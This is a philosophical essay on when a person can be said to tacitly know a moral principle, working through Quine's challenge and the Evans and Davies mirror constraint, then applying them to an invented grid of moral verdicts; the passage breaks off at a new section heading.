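# Tacit knowledge of moral principles and the criteria for attributing it

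## What it means to know a moral principle one cannot state

Tacit knowledge of a moral principle is knowledge that shapes a person's moral judgments although she may be unable to state it. The idea comes from the study of language, where a fluent speaker can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones without being able to recite the rules. It bears on a long-running dispute in ethics over whether moral competence depends on principles at all. It is hard to determine when someone has such knowledge, because her judgments can fit a principle perfectly while the principle plays no part in how she reaches them. The same is true of a neural network trained on human judgments.

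Ines has sat for years on the complaints panel of a housing co-operative. She thinks a tenant was wrong to keep a neighbour's parcel and tell him it never came, and that a man was wrong to go to the beach instead of feeding a neighbour's cat as he had promised. But she sees nothing wrong with what a woman did when she lied to her friend's violent ex-husband about not knowing where the friend was living. Nor does she blame a man who broke a promise to let in the plumber because he was driving a bleeding stranger to hospital. She gives the same answers a month later, when the cases are put to her in another order and with other names, but she can't explain them.

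Each of her answers is a verdict, a judgment about one case. A moral principle is a general statement linking a kind of act or feature to a moral status or to a moral reason. We can easily find one that fits all four verdicts, namely that lying and breaking promises are wrong except to prevent serious harm. Does Ines know this principle?

Ines may know the principle explicitly. Explicit knowledge is knowledge that its possessor can put into words when suitably asked. Perhaps the panel has only ever asked her in a hurry, and a patient friend could get her to state the principle in ten minutes. Or she may know it tacitly: some internal state of hers works as the principle would and explains her verdicts on the parcel, the cat, the ex-husband and the plumber, but she can't state the principle however patiently she is asked. Or she may only conform to it. Conformity is behaviour that fits a principle,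 whatever produces that behaviour. Perhaps her grandmother ruled on hundreds of such cases, and Ines remembers each ruling separately.

People often use "implicit knowledge" to mean only knowledge that has so far gone unspoken. Thomas Nagel proposed a narrower sense in 1969, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes. A patient in psychoanalysis may come to acknowledge a belief she would never have volunteered, and recognise it "from the inside" rather than by watching her own behaviour. Nagel thought that where such recognition is possible in principle, there is good reason to speak of knowledge. In this sense, Ines knows a moral principle implicitly if she cannot state it but would recognise it as hers. She could know it tacitly even if she heard it read out and did not recognise it. Stephen Stich doubted that speakers could ever recognise the technical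 rules of their grammar in Nagel's way. Moral principles are easier to recognise because they use everyday words such as "lie" and "promise". But this familiarity also makes Ines's recognition of a principle weaker evidence that she already knew it, since she may agree with it just because it sounds decent.

### Principles and the dispute over them

The principle that fits Ines's verdicts is absolute, meaning that it settles the verdict whenever it applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* contrasts absolute principles with contributory ones. A contributory principle picks out a feature that counts for or against an act without settling the verdict, so the person judging must weigh it against the act's other features. For example, an act may be worse because it breaks a promise but better because it is kindly meant. If the principle in the plumber case is contributory,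 the broken promise did count against what the man did, but the stranger's bleeding outweighed it.

Some philosophers accept holism of reasons, the view that a feature which is a reason in one case may be no reason, or an opposite one, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour can be a reason to make it, a reason to keep quiet, or neither. Where the remark would offend, holists hold that its humour may be no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the offence.

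Generalism is the view that morality and moral competence depend on principles. W. D. Ross, who held that having promised to do something is always some reason to do it, is a standard example of a generalist. Particularists deny that morality and moral competence depend on principles. They cite cases such as wiping a torturer's brow, which is considerate but no better for being so. On the more defensible version of particularism, some principles may be true, but moral thought does not need a stock of them. Holism, the view that a feature can count in favor of an act in one case and not in another, does not by itself establish particularism. A principle may be hedged, meaning that it states in general terms the condition under which it holds, and cases like the torturer's are not counterexamples to a principle of this kind.

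Moral philosophers usually want a principle to serve either as a standard, which explains why an act is wrong, or as a guide, which an agent can use in deciding what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains what success on the stock market is but is useless as advice. A tacit principle serves a third purpose: it explains why a judge gives the verdicts she gives, and it could do so even if it were a bad principle.

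### Polanyi's sense and Chomsky's

The phrase "tacit knowing" comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with skills. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it. She relies on a pattern of muscular acts in order to attend to the ride, and if she attends to the acts instead, her riding breaks down. Polanyi found the same structure in recognition. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but can diagnose only after practice at the bedside, and a teacher's instructions always leave a gap that the pupil must close himself. He also cited an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed their subjects nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon anticipated the shock at the right syllables but misidentified those syllables when asked.

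Ines is much like these subjects, and one could say simply that she recognizes wrongdoing as a doctor recognizes measles. Noam Chomsky's claim about speakers is of a different kind. From the 1960s on, he attributed unconscious rules of grammar to them to explain how they can understand endlessly many new sentences after meeting a limited number. A linguist can write out such a rule in full, but the speaker cannot, and she usually lacks the concepts in it too (few people who speak perfect English could say what a determiner is). Polanyi, by contrast, thought that even a scientific study of the cyclist's movements would always be incomplete.

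The cyclist also appears in the discussion of Chomsky's view, as a warning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that equations from physics describe her path round a corner, but nobody needs to suppose that she knows them. This is consistent with Polanyi's view, which credits her with knowing the muscular acts and not the equations. Chomsky's claim is closer to saying that she knows the equations, so it needs much more argument. It also matters most for moral principles, because only Chomsky's picture gives Ines a definite principle to know, one that a theorist could state correctly or incorrectly.

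Ines's own experience won't settle whether she is relying on a principle she cannot state. She may report that she just sees that keeping the parcel was wrong. But people also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, and that isn't evidence that grammar lacks rules.

### Quine's challenge

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, W. V. Quine (1970) argued that Chomsky had skipped a step between showing that a grammar fits what people say and concluding that it guides them. Quine imagined two grammars of English that have different rules but allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from one grammar, boys at another school learn it from the other, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it describes it truly,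 but must be a cause of the behavior to guide it. He added that a rule can guide only people who can state it.

The speech of native English speakers fits both grammars, although they learned neither. Quine granted that speakers must have some habit of building sentences out of parts, since nobody learns infinitely many sentences one by one. But he questioned the further claim that they unconsciously follow one grammar and not the other.

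Ines and her four cases are enough to state the moral version. In one set of principles, lying is wrong except to prevent serious harm, and breaking a promise is wrong except to prevent serious harm. In another, lies and broken promises are the only breaches of faith, and breaches of faith are wrong except to prevent serious harm. If "breach of faith" is just a label for the two kinds of act, the sets yield the same verdicts on lies and promises in every possible case. They differ in that the exception for serious harm appears twice in the first set and once in the second. What could make one of them the set that Ines follows?

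This problem is harder than having too few cases, because no further verdict will help decide between the two sets about breaches of faith. One more case would help with the principle that betraying someone's trust is wrong, except to prevent serious harm. That principle also fits all four of her verdicts, but it implies a different verdict from the others on a lie to a man who never believed a word the speaker said.

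Asking Ines whether she has one exception or two may not settle the matter, since she could fairly reply that she doesn't know what the difference would be. Quine considered the same move for grammar. Suppose one grammar divides a sentence "ABC" into "AB" and "C", and another divides it into "A" and "BC". A linguist who asks a native speaker which division is real is asking a question he does not yet understand. Simplicity is not much help either. If one set of principles were far simpler than every rival, a theorist could adopt it for that reason without making any claim about anybody's mind. The claim about minds adds something only where there are manageable rivals.

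Quine did not conclude that the question has no answer. He wanted criteria, and he suggested that they would have to involve dispositions beyond accepting or rejecting sentences, such as a readiness to make certain inferences and not others. A moral counterpart is easy to imagine. Suppose someone convinces Ines that serious harm does not excuse a lie after all. If a single exception was at work in her, one would expect her to become stricter about promises too; if there were two, promises might stay where they were. (The test is not clean, because she might also reason from lies to promises by analogy.)

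King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine, disputes it, and argues that generative grammar can absorb the criticism anyway. Whoever is right, Quine's position is weak in requiring that a person be able to state a rule for it to guide him. When the Danish boys are sixty and have forgotten every line of their textbooks, neither grammar guides any of them by Quine's definition. Yet they may well still differ in how they produce English, and that difference is one of cause and effect, which is what Quine said guiding was. If guiding requires a cause but not the ability to state the rule, there is room for tacit knowledge. Martin Davies's mirror constraint is an attempt to say what sort of cause it would have to be. It requires the structure of derivations in a theory to match the structure of causes in the person the theory describes.

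### Why conformity is not the test

An observer can collect a person's verdicts, but verdicts that fit a set of principles are not enough to establish that the person knows those principles. Falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies without knowing it. If conformity were enough for knowledge, Ines would know both sets of principles about breaches of faith, along with every other equivalent set a logician could write down. A woman who only remembered her grandmother's rulings would also give the same verdicts as Ines on the cases the grandmother covered.

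Jerry Fodor defended an inference that gives matching behaviour more weight. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it, if the best simulation of what a person does runs through certain instructions, then the person tacitly knows those instructions, because like effects have like causes. Quine's example of the two schools challenges this inference, because the boys' speech is alike but has different causes. Fodor could answer that the inference is only inductive, and that he asked for an optimal simulation, not just any machine with the right output. But his argument then depends heavily on what "optimal" means. If a simulation has to share the person's inner workings to count as optimal, the attribution of tacit knowledge rests on those workings rather than on matching behaviour.

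Someone can also know a principle without always giving verdicts that conform to it. Speakers who know their grammar make mistakes when they are tired. Ines may likewise misread a file, or go easy on a tenant she likes, and give a verdict that conflicts with her own principle. The connection between principle and verdict is even looser for contributory principles. Suppose she treats every lie as counting against an act. She still holds that the woman who lied to the violent ex-husband did right, because more counted on the other side, so her verdict alone neither conforms to the principle nor violates it. One subtler test is whether she thinks silence would have been better if it had worked as well. Verdicts are still evidence, however. If Ines's verdicts conflicted with the principle more often than they fit it, and nothing such as tiredness or favouritism explained the conflicts, there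 would be no reason left to credit her with the principle.

### What depends on the answer

A person who judges moral cases competently but can cite no principles may at first seem to be evidence for particularism. Generalists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, that her ability would be inexplicable unless she had at least implicit knowledge of regularities connecting the non-moral features of acts with their moral ones. Moral principles, they add, specify such regularities. Particularists answer that she knows something looser, the range of ways in which a feature can matter. Competent speakers know the word "and" in this way. They understand it in both "two and two make four" and "And what do you think you are doing?" without deriving either use from a core meaning.

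Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge defended generalism at book length. As Leibowitz describes their view in *Explaining Moral Knowledge* (2014), a person of practical wisdom already knows every kind of feature that could matter, can articulate them all, and deduces her verdict from an exceptionless principle. Leibowitz objected that armchair reflection cannot show how a person reaches her verdicts. One might suppose that she makes the deduction unconsciously, but then she can no longer articulate the features, and armchair reflection is no better at discovering unconscious processes. That seems right, and it applies to particularists too, who cannot infer from her silence that she is exercising a skill. Ines's shrug is compatible with a tacit principle, a long memory for cases or trained perception. Evidence that a tacit principle produces her verdicts would favour generalism about moral competence,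 but it would leave open whether morality itself depends on principles, since her principle might be mistaken.

The answer also affects what we can expect of her in new cases. If she has only her grandmother's rulings, we can expect nothing beyond them. If she has a skill, she may be like Leibowitz's off-road motorcyclist, who copes well on ground slightly different from what she trained on but may need to practise again on ground wholly unlike it. If she knows a principle about lies, she should be able to apply it to any lie she recognises as one, however strange the setting. McKeever and Ridge expected this much of their wise judge, Wanda, who can assess the practices of an entirely alien culture once she has the non-moral facts. Leibowitz compared her with Wendy, who is just as reliable at home and in similar places but forms no moral judgment in radically alien ones. He saw no obvious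 reason to deny that Wendy is wise.

Suppose Wendy has verdicts about lies told at home but none about lies told among strangers. Why she falls silent matters when deciding whether to attribute a principle to her. She may be unable to tell what counts as an assertion among strangers, and so what counts as a lie. In that case, she could still have the principle but be unable to apply it. If she can see that a stranger is lying and still has no view of it, then whatever produces her verdicts at home is not working as a general rule about lies.

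## The Evans and Davies criterion: causes that match the structure of a theory

Quine wanted a way to tell which grammar guides a speaker when several fit everything she says. Gareth Evans offered one in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), and Martin Davies reworked it during the 1980s. Both wrote about theories of meaning, which derive the meanings of whole sentences from the meanings of their words. They held that a person tacitly knows such a theory if the causes of her judgments are organised in the same way as the theory's derivations. Evans explained the idea with a made-up language small enough to write out in full.

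### A language of 100 sentences

The language has ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence consists of one name and one predicate, so there are 100 sentences. The name "a" refers to John and "b" refers to Harry. The predicate "F" applies to bald things and "G" to happy things, so "Fa" means that John is bald.

One theory of this language is just a list. It has 100 axioms, or basic statements, and each gives the conditions under which one sentence is true:

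- The sentence "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald.
- The sentence "Ga" is true if and only if John is happy.
- The sentence "Fb" is true if and only if Harry is bald.

The other 97 are of the same kind. There is nothing to derive, because every fact about a sentence is already an axiom.

A structured theory starts from the words. It has ten axioms for the names, ten for the predicates and one for combining them, such as these:

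- "a" refers to John.
- An object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald.
- A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the object the name refers to satisfies the predicate.

The meaning of "Fa" now has to be derived. By the rule of combination, "Fa" is true if and only if the object that "a" refers to satisfies "F". By the axiom for "a", that object is John. By the axiom for "F", John satisfies "F" if and only if he is bald. So "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The derivation for "Ga" also uses the axiom for "a", and the derivation for "Fb" also uses the axiom for "F". Each word's axiom is used in ten derivations, and the rule of combination is used in all 100.

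A theorist can also use just twenty axioms by building the rule of combination into the axioms for the predicates. The axiom for "F" then states that a sentence joining "F" to a name is true if and only if the thing the name refers to is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post surveying the debate, compares the three theories and asks what could justify ascribing one of them to a speaker when all three agree about every sentence.

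A speaker's answers alone can't justify attributing tacit knowledge of a theory to her, since she could conform to the theory without knowing it. But only a structured theory could explain how she understands a sentence she has never heard, such as "Gb" when she has heard only "Ga" and "Fb".

### One state behind ten judgments

Evans's remedy was to connect each axiom about a word with a disposition in the speaker. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, set out the definition in full before criticising it. A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if and only if she has the following disposition. When she hears "a" joined to any predicate, and she tacitly knows what property a thing must have to satisfy that predicate, she will judge that the utterance is true if and only if John has that property. Similarly, she tacitly knows that "F" applies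 to bald things if, given any name whose reference she tacitly knows, she will judge that "F" joined to that name is true if and only if the thing it refers to is bald.

A speaker who has merely memorised the list also fits these definitions if a disposition is only a tendency. She gets "Fa", "Ga" and the other eight sentences about John right, so she tends to judge correctly whenever a predicate is joined to "a". Evans therefore required dispositions in what he called a "full-blooded" sense. Someone who ascribes a full-blooded disposition claims that a single underlying state causes the whole pattern of judgments.

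This gives a definite count. Someone who tacitly knows the structured theory has twenty states, one for each word. Two of them help to cause her judgment about any given sentence, and each of them helps to cause ten judgments. Someone who tacitly knows the list has 100 states, and each causes one judgment. The two speakers understand every sentence alike, yet there is now a fact about them that makes one theory right for one and wrong for the other. (Evans did not think these states were beliefs, since a speaker can use them only for speaking and understanding.)

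### The mirror constraint

Davies's 1987 version leaves out the interlocking dispositions and compares derivations with causes directly. *Interpreting Images*, a book chapter on how people understand pictures, explains it with four sentences: "John is happy", "John is sad", "Harry is happy" and "Harry is sad". In a structured theory, the axioms that give the meanings of "John is happy" and "Harry is sad" are enough to give the meanings of the other two, because they cover both names and both predicates. A speaker tacitly knows that theory only if her states are related in the same way. The states that cause her to judge correctly what "John is happy" and "Harry is sad" mean must together be enough to cause her to judge correctly what the other two mean.

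We can also state Davies's idea in terms of common factors. When the derivations of several sentences use the same axiom, a single state of the speaker must help cause all the corresponding judgments. This state is the causal common factor, and the mirror constraint is the requirement that there be one.

The match has to hold in both directions. The condition in *Interpreting Images* requires only that where derivations share an axiom, the corresponding judgments share a cause. On that reading, the list theory passes for every speaker, because none of its axioms helps to derive more than one sentence. A full match also requires that where one state lies behind ten judgments, their derivations share an axiom. The list theory then fails for a speaker who has one state for "a", just as the structured theory fails for a speaker who has memorised 100 sentences.

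The constraint limits which theory a theorist may ascribe to a particular person, but it doesn't affect whether the theory is correct about the language. A grammarian might have good reasons to publish the structured theory, such as brevity, and still be wrong to ascribe it to a tourist who has learned all 100 sentences from a phrasebook.

The criterion also allows for mixed cases. Suppose a speaker learned the ten sentences about John by rote as a child and learned the rest of the language properly later. The theory to ascribe to her has 29 axioms: one for each of the ten sentences about John, one for each of the nine other names and one for each of the ten predicates. It is ugly, but it matches the causes of her understanding, which neither the list theory nor a fully structured theory does. People who have learned something over many years, from several teachers, may well be like this.

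### Syst and List

Davies illustrated the difference with two imaginary readers, Syst and List, who read aloud three-letter strings with five possible letters in each position. Fifteen letter-sound rules, five for each position, fix the pronunciation of all 125 strings, and both readers pronounce every string correctly. Syst has one state for each rule. Three of these states together produce her pronunciation of each string, and each state contributes to 25 strings. List has 125 separate states, one for each string.

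Nobody could tell them apart by listening, and there is no 126th string to test them on. Evidence of the difference has to come from how each learned to read, what they lose when something goes wrong, and how they respond to correction.

The first kind of evidence comes from learning. Five strings are enough to include every letter in every position. Once Syst has learned from them what each letter contributes, she has all fifteen states and can read the other 120 strings without further lessons. After the same five strings, List can read only those five. In Evans's language, the corresponding evidence would be that speakers come to understand new sentences once they have heard the words in other sentences. A single success with a new string is weak evidence, though, because a reader might manage it by analogy with a similar-looking string.

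If an injury destroys one of Syst's states, she will have trouble with the 25 strings that have a particular letter in a particular position. An injury that destroys one of List's states takes away one string and leaves the other 124. Wright reported the same test for Evans's language. The structured theory would gain support if speakers who lost a sentence through forgetfulness, disease or damage tended to lose the other sentences containing one or both of its words.

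The remaining test is how each reader revises her readings when corrected. Suppose a teacher tells both readers that the middle letter of one string has a longer sound than they have been giving it. Syst changes one state, which also changes her reading of 24 other strings, whereas List changes only her reading of that string. *Interpreting Images* gives a familiar example with chess diagrams. Someone who finds out that she was wrong about which figurine stands for the king in one diagram will reinterpret the king in every diagram. The teacher has to say which letter was wrong, because if she says only that the whole string sounded wrong, Syst could correct any of three states or treat the string as an exception.

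A person's success with something new is limited evidence of what she already knew. Many readers of *Jabberwocky* understood "he chortled" when they first read it, although the word had never appeared before. By the end of the line, they may have had a state that would also let them understand "she chortled", and so met Davies's condition. But they acquired that state while understanding the line, so it can't have been what enabled them to understand it.

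With Syst and List, Davies could simply stipulate what the states were. With a real reader, an investigator has to infer them. The attribution of tacit knowledge is still informative, because it implies what would happen if someone changed a state directly. If Syst's state for a letter changed, 25 pronunciations should change together. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that this is what an attribution of tacit knowledge offers beyond mere conformity. (Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions, while Budding argues that some language models can.)

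### Why the rule need not be a stored sentence

Syst's state for a letter counts as tacit knowledge of the rule because of its effects. It contributes the right sound whenever the letter appears in the right position in any of the 25 strings. A piece of wiring with no text in it could have the same effects, so Syst doesn't need an internal statement of the rule.

An expert system such as Cyc is an artificial intelligence program that works from a store of written statements. Budding counts this as explicit knowledge, because the program looks up the relevant statement and uses it to reach its output. ("Explicit" here describes how the program holds the rule, not whether it could state the rule when asked.) A speaker with an inner text of that kind could also satisfy the mirror constraint, which allows the rule to be held explicitly or tacitly. If she consulted the entry for "a" whenever she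 heard a sentence about John, that entry would be a common cause of all ten judgments.

A stored sentence would not be enough by itself for tacit knowledge, either. Suppose the sentence "'a' refers to John" were written in a part of a speaker's brain that never sent any signals. It would explain none of her judgments, so its presence would not mean that she tacitly knew the axiom.

### A hundred brain compartments

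Davies found a case in which the pattern of loss is misleading. A person has 100 compartments in his brain, and each holds a written axiom from the list theory. When he hears a sentence, he uses the axiom in that sentence's compartment. Intuitively, he knows only the list theory.

But the compartments happen to stand in ten rows and ten columns, with a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Nutrients reach the compartments along the rows and columns. If the flow along John's row stops, the man loses every sentence about John at once, as if he had lost a single state for John's name.

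He also satisfies the causal condition as stated above. He understands "Harry is sad" partly because nutrients are flowing along Harry's row, and "John is happy" partly because they are flowing down the column for "is happy". With all the compartments already full, those two flows are enough for him to understand "Harry is happy". By this condition, then, he knows the structured theory, which seems wrong.

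Davies's solution was to add a condition on revision to the definition. If a speaker knows the structured theory, a change in what she takes one sentence to mean must correspondingly change what she takes the related sentences to mean. The man with the compartments fails this test because changing the axiom in one compartment does nothing to the other 99. The nutrients keep the axioms available but don't affect what the axioms are about.

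This makes revision better evidence than loss, but *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* asks why another case like the nutrients could not also satisfy the new condition. It objects that Davies has tightened the causal requirement without explaining what makes a cause informational.

We can construct such a case by adding a tiny clerk who inspects the man's compartments every night. If the axiom for one sentence in John's row has changed so that it is now about Jack, the clerk changes the other nine to match. Revisions then spread just as they would in someone who knew the structured theory, but each of the man's judgments still comes from its own compartment. One could reply, with some justice, that the clerk is in effect applying an axiom about what the name refers to, so the man contains the structured theory after all. But the clerk works only when the man revises, and he has no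 part in a judgment that comes from an axiom nobody has ever changed. Evans wanted a single state that helps to cause all ten judgments, and even evidence from revision doesn't quite establish that there is one.

### Wright's objections

Wright asked why a theorist should ascribe the structured theory even when all the evidence points to twenty states. She could keep the list of 100 axioms and add the hypothesis that some single brain state helps to explain the speaker's competence with every sentence containing "a". Since the list would already give the meanings and the hypothesis would cover the causes, she would not need an axiom about what "a" refers to. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports that Wright also complained that the structure inside the speaker might be responding only to the forms of words and not to their meanings. The post also reports Alexander Miller's reply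 that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the constraints on it ensure that it delivers the right meanings, whatever its axioms are about.

Miller's reply may entitle the theory to its name, but it doesn't explain why anyone should prefer axioms about words to Wright's list with its extra hypothesis. The example of the hundred compartments suggests a better answer. The flow of nutrients along John's row also helps to explain the man's competence with every sentence about John, so Wright's hypothesis is as true of him as of a speaker who understands John's name. To distinguish the two, the theorist has to add that the state makes all ten judgments be about John, and that a suitable change in it would make all ten be about somebody else. This more or less restates the axiom that "a" refers to John. She still has to explain what entitles her to describe the state in terms of meaning, but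 Wright's objection doesn't threaten the causal claim, since his own hypothesis already includes the single state.

Wright also noticed that Evans counted twenty states for a theory with twenty-one axioms, with no state corresponding to the rule of combination. Someone with Evans's twenty dispositions already understands every sentence that joins a name to a predicate, so a separate disposition for the rule would add nothing. Yet without the rule, the theory couldn't yield the meaning of any sentence. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of what the theory's axioms describe.

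Davies's answer again relies on revision. Suppose speakers decide that joining a name to a predicate will now deny that the thing named has the property, so that "Fa" is true if and only if John is not bald. If a speaker has one state for combination, changing that state would change her understanding of all 100 sentences. If combination is instead built into each of her ten predicate states, changing the state for "F" would affect the ten sentences containing "F" but not "Ga". Evidence about learning would hardly distinguish these two speakers, since either can understand a new sentence once she knows its words. So the objection succeeds against Evans's definition, but on Davies's version the twenty-first axiom can have a state of its own.

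The charge of circularity is easier to answer. Evans explained tacit knowledge of names in terms of tacit knowledge of predicates, and tacit knowledge of predicates in terms of tacit knowledge of names. Wright accepted that our ordinary idea of understanding a word is circular in much the same way, but he thought a description of a disposition should not be. He compared Evans's account to defining a metal's ductility by its behaviour when it has certain other dispositions, and then finding that those dispositions can be defined only for metals already assumed to be ductile. Davies's version avoids the circle because it refers only to judgments about whole sentences and the states that cause them, and so does not use the notion of tacit knowledge to explain tacit knowledge.

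Wright's remaining objection was about evidence. If Evans was right, nobody could even make a good guess at the categories of a speaker's language without data on which new sentences learners can understand after which lessons, and on which sentences people lose the ability to understand together. Philosophers writing theories of meaning had collected no such data. They had taken their categories more or less from the logician Gottlob Frege and relied on their intuitions about what sentences mean. Wright thought this was a strange method if Evans had described the project correctly, but he admitted that it might show only that people in the field had not grasped what the project required.

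In *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), Miller defended the mirror constraint on theories of meaning. Anyone who agrees with him has to accept that evidence about acquisition, loss and revision is relevant, and that theorists who have none cannot yet justifiably ascribe a structured theory to anyone. Wright's objection does not refute the criterion, but it is a strong objection to attributing tacit knowledge without empirical evidence. It applies equally outside the study of language, whenever someone writes down a set of rules that fits people's judgments and then credits those people with knowing the rules.

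Evans thought that a satisfactory account of the speaker's brain would settle the matter. Wright disagreed, because we would choose between accounts of the brain partly by how well they explained the patterns of learning and loss. He added that it was unclear what makes something one state of the brain and not two. This is still a problem, because the criterion depends on counting states. In practice an investigator will have to count states by their effects, and treat as one state whatever she can change only as a unit.

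### Wright's pigeons and Miller's reply

Wright offered an alternative based on an analogy with homing pigeons. A pigeon can find its way home from a place it has never seen. To explain how, a theorist could write a program that takes in what the bird can sense in a given place and outputs an instruction to fly towards a particular object. Engineers could then work out how a physical device might run the program, and biologists could find out whether pigeons embody such a device. Nobody would be tempted to think that the pigeon knows the program. Wright suggested treating a theory of meaning the same way. Philosophers would devise a program that derives a sentence's meaning from its structure, and scientists would find out whether and how speakers embody it.

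Wright thought this suited philosophers' methods better, because they can devise the program from the armchair. It also loosens the link between axioms and states. Each axiom must correspond to something in the speaker, but he saw no reason why the correspondence should be one-to-one, or why each state should be the basis of a separate disposition. His one firm requirement was that the program be finite, since we don't understand how anyone could build a computer that held infinitely many unconnected pieces of information.

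Miller argued that this proposal presupposes the Evans and Davies account, and Evans's language helps to show why. The list theory for that language has only 100 axioms, so it is finite, and it gives the right meaning for every sentence. To claim that a speaker embodies the structured program and not the list, a scientist needs some condition on how the parts of a program must correspond to causes in the speaker. The mirror constraint is such a condition. Some correspondence is still required if several states can together play the role of one axiom, although it is less direct.

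Wright admitted that his proposal urgently needs an account of what it is for a system to embody information. Davies's condition on revision provides at least part of that account. It says that a state can embody the information that "a" refers to John only if, when the speaker changes what they take "Fa" to be about, they make the same change for the other nine sentences containing "a".

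## Carrying the criterion over to moral principles: a worked example

Evans used a language of 100 sentences to show how one state could underlie many judgments. A grid of 25 moral cases can do the same for ethics. Suppose the housing co-operative asks Ines to rate cases, each combining one of five kinds of act with one of five circumstances. A score of 10 means the act was as wrong as anything the panel sees, 0 means there was nothing wrong with it, and a negative score means it was the right thing to do.

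**Illustration: Ines's verdicts on 25 cases (all numbers invented)**

| | For a small gain (+1) | With the other person's consent (−2) | To spare someone's feelings (−1) | To someone in one's care (+3) | To save a life (−9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a promise (3) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 | −6 |
| Lying (4) | 5 | 2 | 3 | 7 | −5 |
| Taking property (5) | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | −4 |
| Humiliating (6) | 7 | 4 | 5 | 9 | −3 |
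| Injuring (7) | 8 | 5 | 6 | 10 | −2 |

One theory of these verdicts is a list of 25 rules, each covering one case. The structured theory has ten weights, shown in brackets, and a rule that adds them. Lying weighs 4 and acting for a small gain weighs 1, so a lie told for a small gain scores 5.

### What ten weights can do

Suppose a newcomer to the panel learns only the nine verdicts in the row for lying and the column for small gain. In that column, injuring scores 3 more than lying (8 against 5). If verdicts are additive, injuring must score 3 more than lying in every other circumstance too. Lying to save a life scores −5, so injuring someone to save a life must score −2. The newcomer can work out the other fifteen verdicts in the same way. If she is only building up a list, she can't work out any of the remaining sixteen from the nine she has learned.

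Under the mirror constraint, Ines tacitly knows the structured theory only if one of her states helps to cause all five verdicts on lying, another helps to cause all five on saving a life, and so on for the other eight weights. The tests of loss and revision then work as they did for Syst and List. If Ines lost her weight for lying, five verdicts would change: a lie told for a small gain would score 1, and a lie told to save a life would score −9. If a colleague persuaded her that lying is worse than she had thought, raising its weight from 4 to 6, the row for lying would become 7, 4, 5, 9 and −3. If she had a list instead, losing or revising one rule would change one verdict.

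The 25 verdicts fit more than one set of weights. If we subtract 4 from the weight of every act and add 4 to the weight of every circumstance, all 25 sums stay the same. But on the new weights, lying has no weight, breaking a promise counts slightly in an act's favour, and the other person's consent makes things worse. The two sets of weights have the same structure, so we can't use the mirror constraint to choose between them. A verdict on a plain lie, told in none of the five circumstances, would help, because if Ines gives it 4, lying itself counts against an act for her.

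### A bluff at cards

Suppose the case of lying with consent is a bluff in a card game whose players have all agreed to bluffing. The weights give it a score of 2, which is mildly wrong, but Ines gives it 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the view of Mark Lance and Margaret Little, who used the example of a game in which deception is part of the fun. They held that a moral generalisation can fail there because it has lost its point, even though no other principle outweighs it. This is an example of holism, because a feature that counts against most acts doesn't count against this one.

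Changing a weight won't account for the bluff. If consent weighed −4, the bluff would score 0, but the other four verdicts in the column would also fall by 2 each. So the theory needs a separate axiom for the bluff, and Ines needs a separate state. Her state for lying now helps cause only four verdicts. The exception can also mislead a newcomer. If the bluff is one of the nine cases she learns from, she will infer that an act with consent scores 5 less than the same act done for a small gain, and she will score injuring someone with consent at 3 instead of 5.

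Some philosophers would say that the bluff is no exception, because the theory attached the weight to the wrong feature. In his half of Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Garrett Cullity reports an argument of this kind by Roger Crisp. Crisp observed that lying is only sometimes dishonest, and that it is dishonesty that always counts against an act. On this view, an agreed bluff never had the weight of 4. But without that weight the sum would be −2, as if the players' agreement made bluffing admirable. Consent can make a wrong less serious, but there is no wrong here for it to reduce, so the weight for consent needs a qualification too.

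Under the criterion, which description fits Ines is a factual question, whichever is better as ethics. She may have one state that responds to all lies and another that cancels its effect when the lie is an agreed bluff. If she lost the second state, the bluff would go back to 2. Or she may have only one state, which responds to dishonesty, and then she has no separate exception to lose.

### When a theory turns into a list

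A judge's knowledge becomes more list-like when it includes exceptions with nothing in common, each produced by its own state, but holism does not by itself make it list-like. Suppose that being in someone's care doubles the wrongness of what they do to you instead of adding 3. Verdicts would no longer be additive, and nine of them would no longer fix the other sixteen by the method above, but a single state could still underlie all five verdicts in that column. The same would be true if consent removed the wrong from every act.

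The structured theory began with eleven axioms: ten weights and a rule of addition. With one exception it has twelve, and a newcomer who has learned the exception and nine suitable ordinary verdicts can work out the other fifteen. With eight exceptions it has nineteen axioms, and she can work out eight verdicts. With fourteen exceptions it has 25 axioms, as many as the list. If all sixteen cases outside the row for lying and the column for small gain are exceptions, the theory has 27 axioms and she has no verdicts left to work out. The theory would also fit the remaining nine verdicts whatever they were, because some set of weights fits any nine numbers in one row and one column.

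Even then, one state in Ines could help to cause all five verdicts on lying, and another all five on small gain. But each of the other eight weights would help to cause only one verdict, and so would do no more than a rule on a list. Tacit knowledge of principles therefore comes in degrees. It can also be uneven, as it was for the speaker who learned her sentences about John by rote. Ines might have a principle about lying but only a list of rulings about humiliation. It is more useful to say which principles she knows, and how many of her verdicts each helps to explain, than to pick an arbitrary number of shared verdicts at which knowledge begins.

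### Weighing

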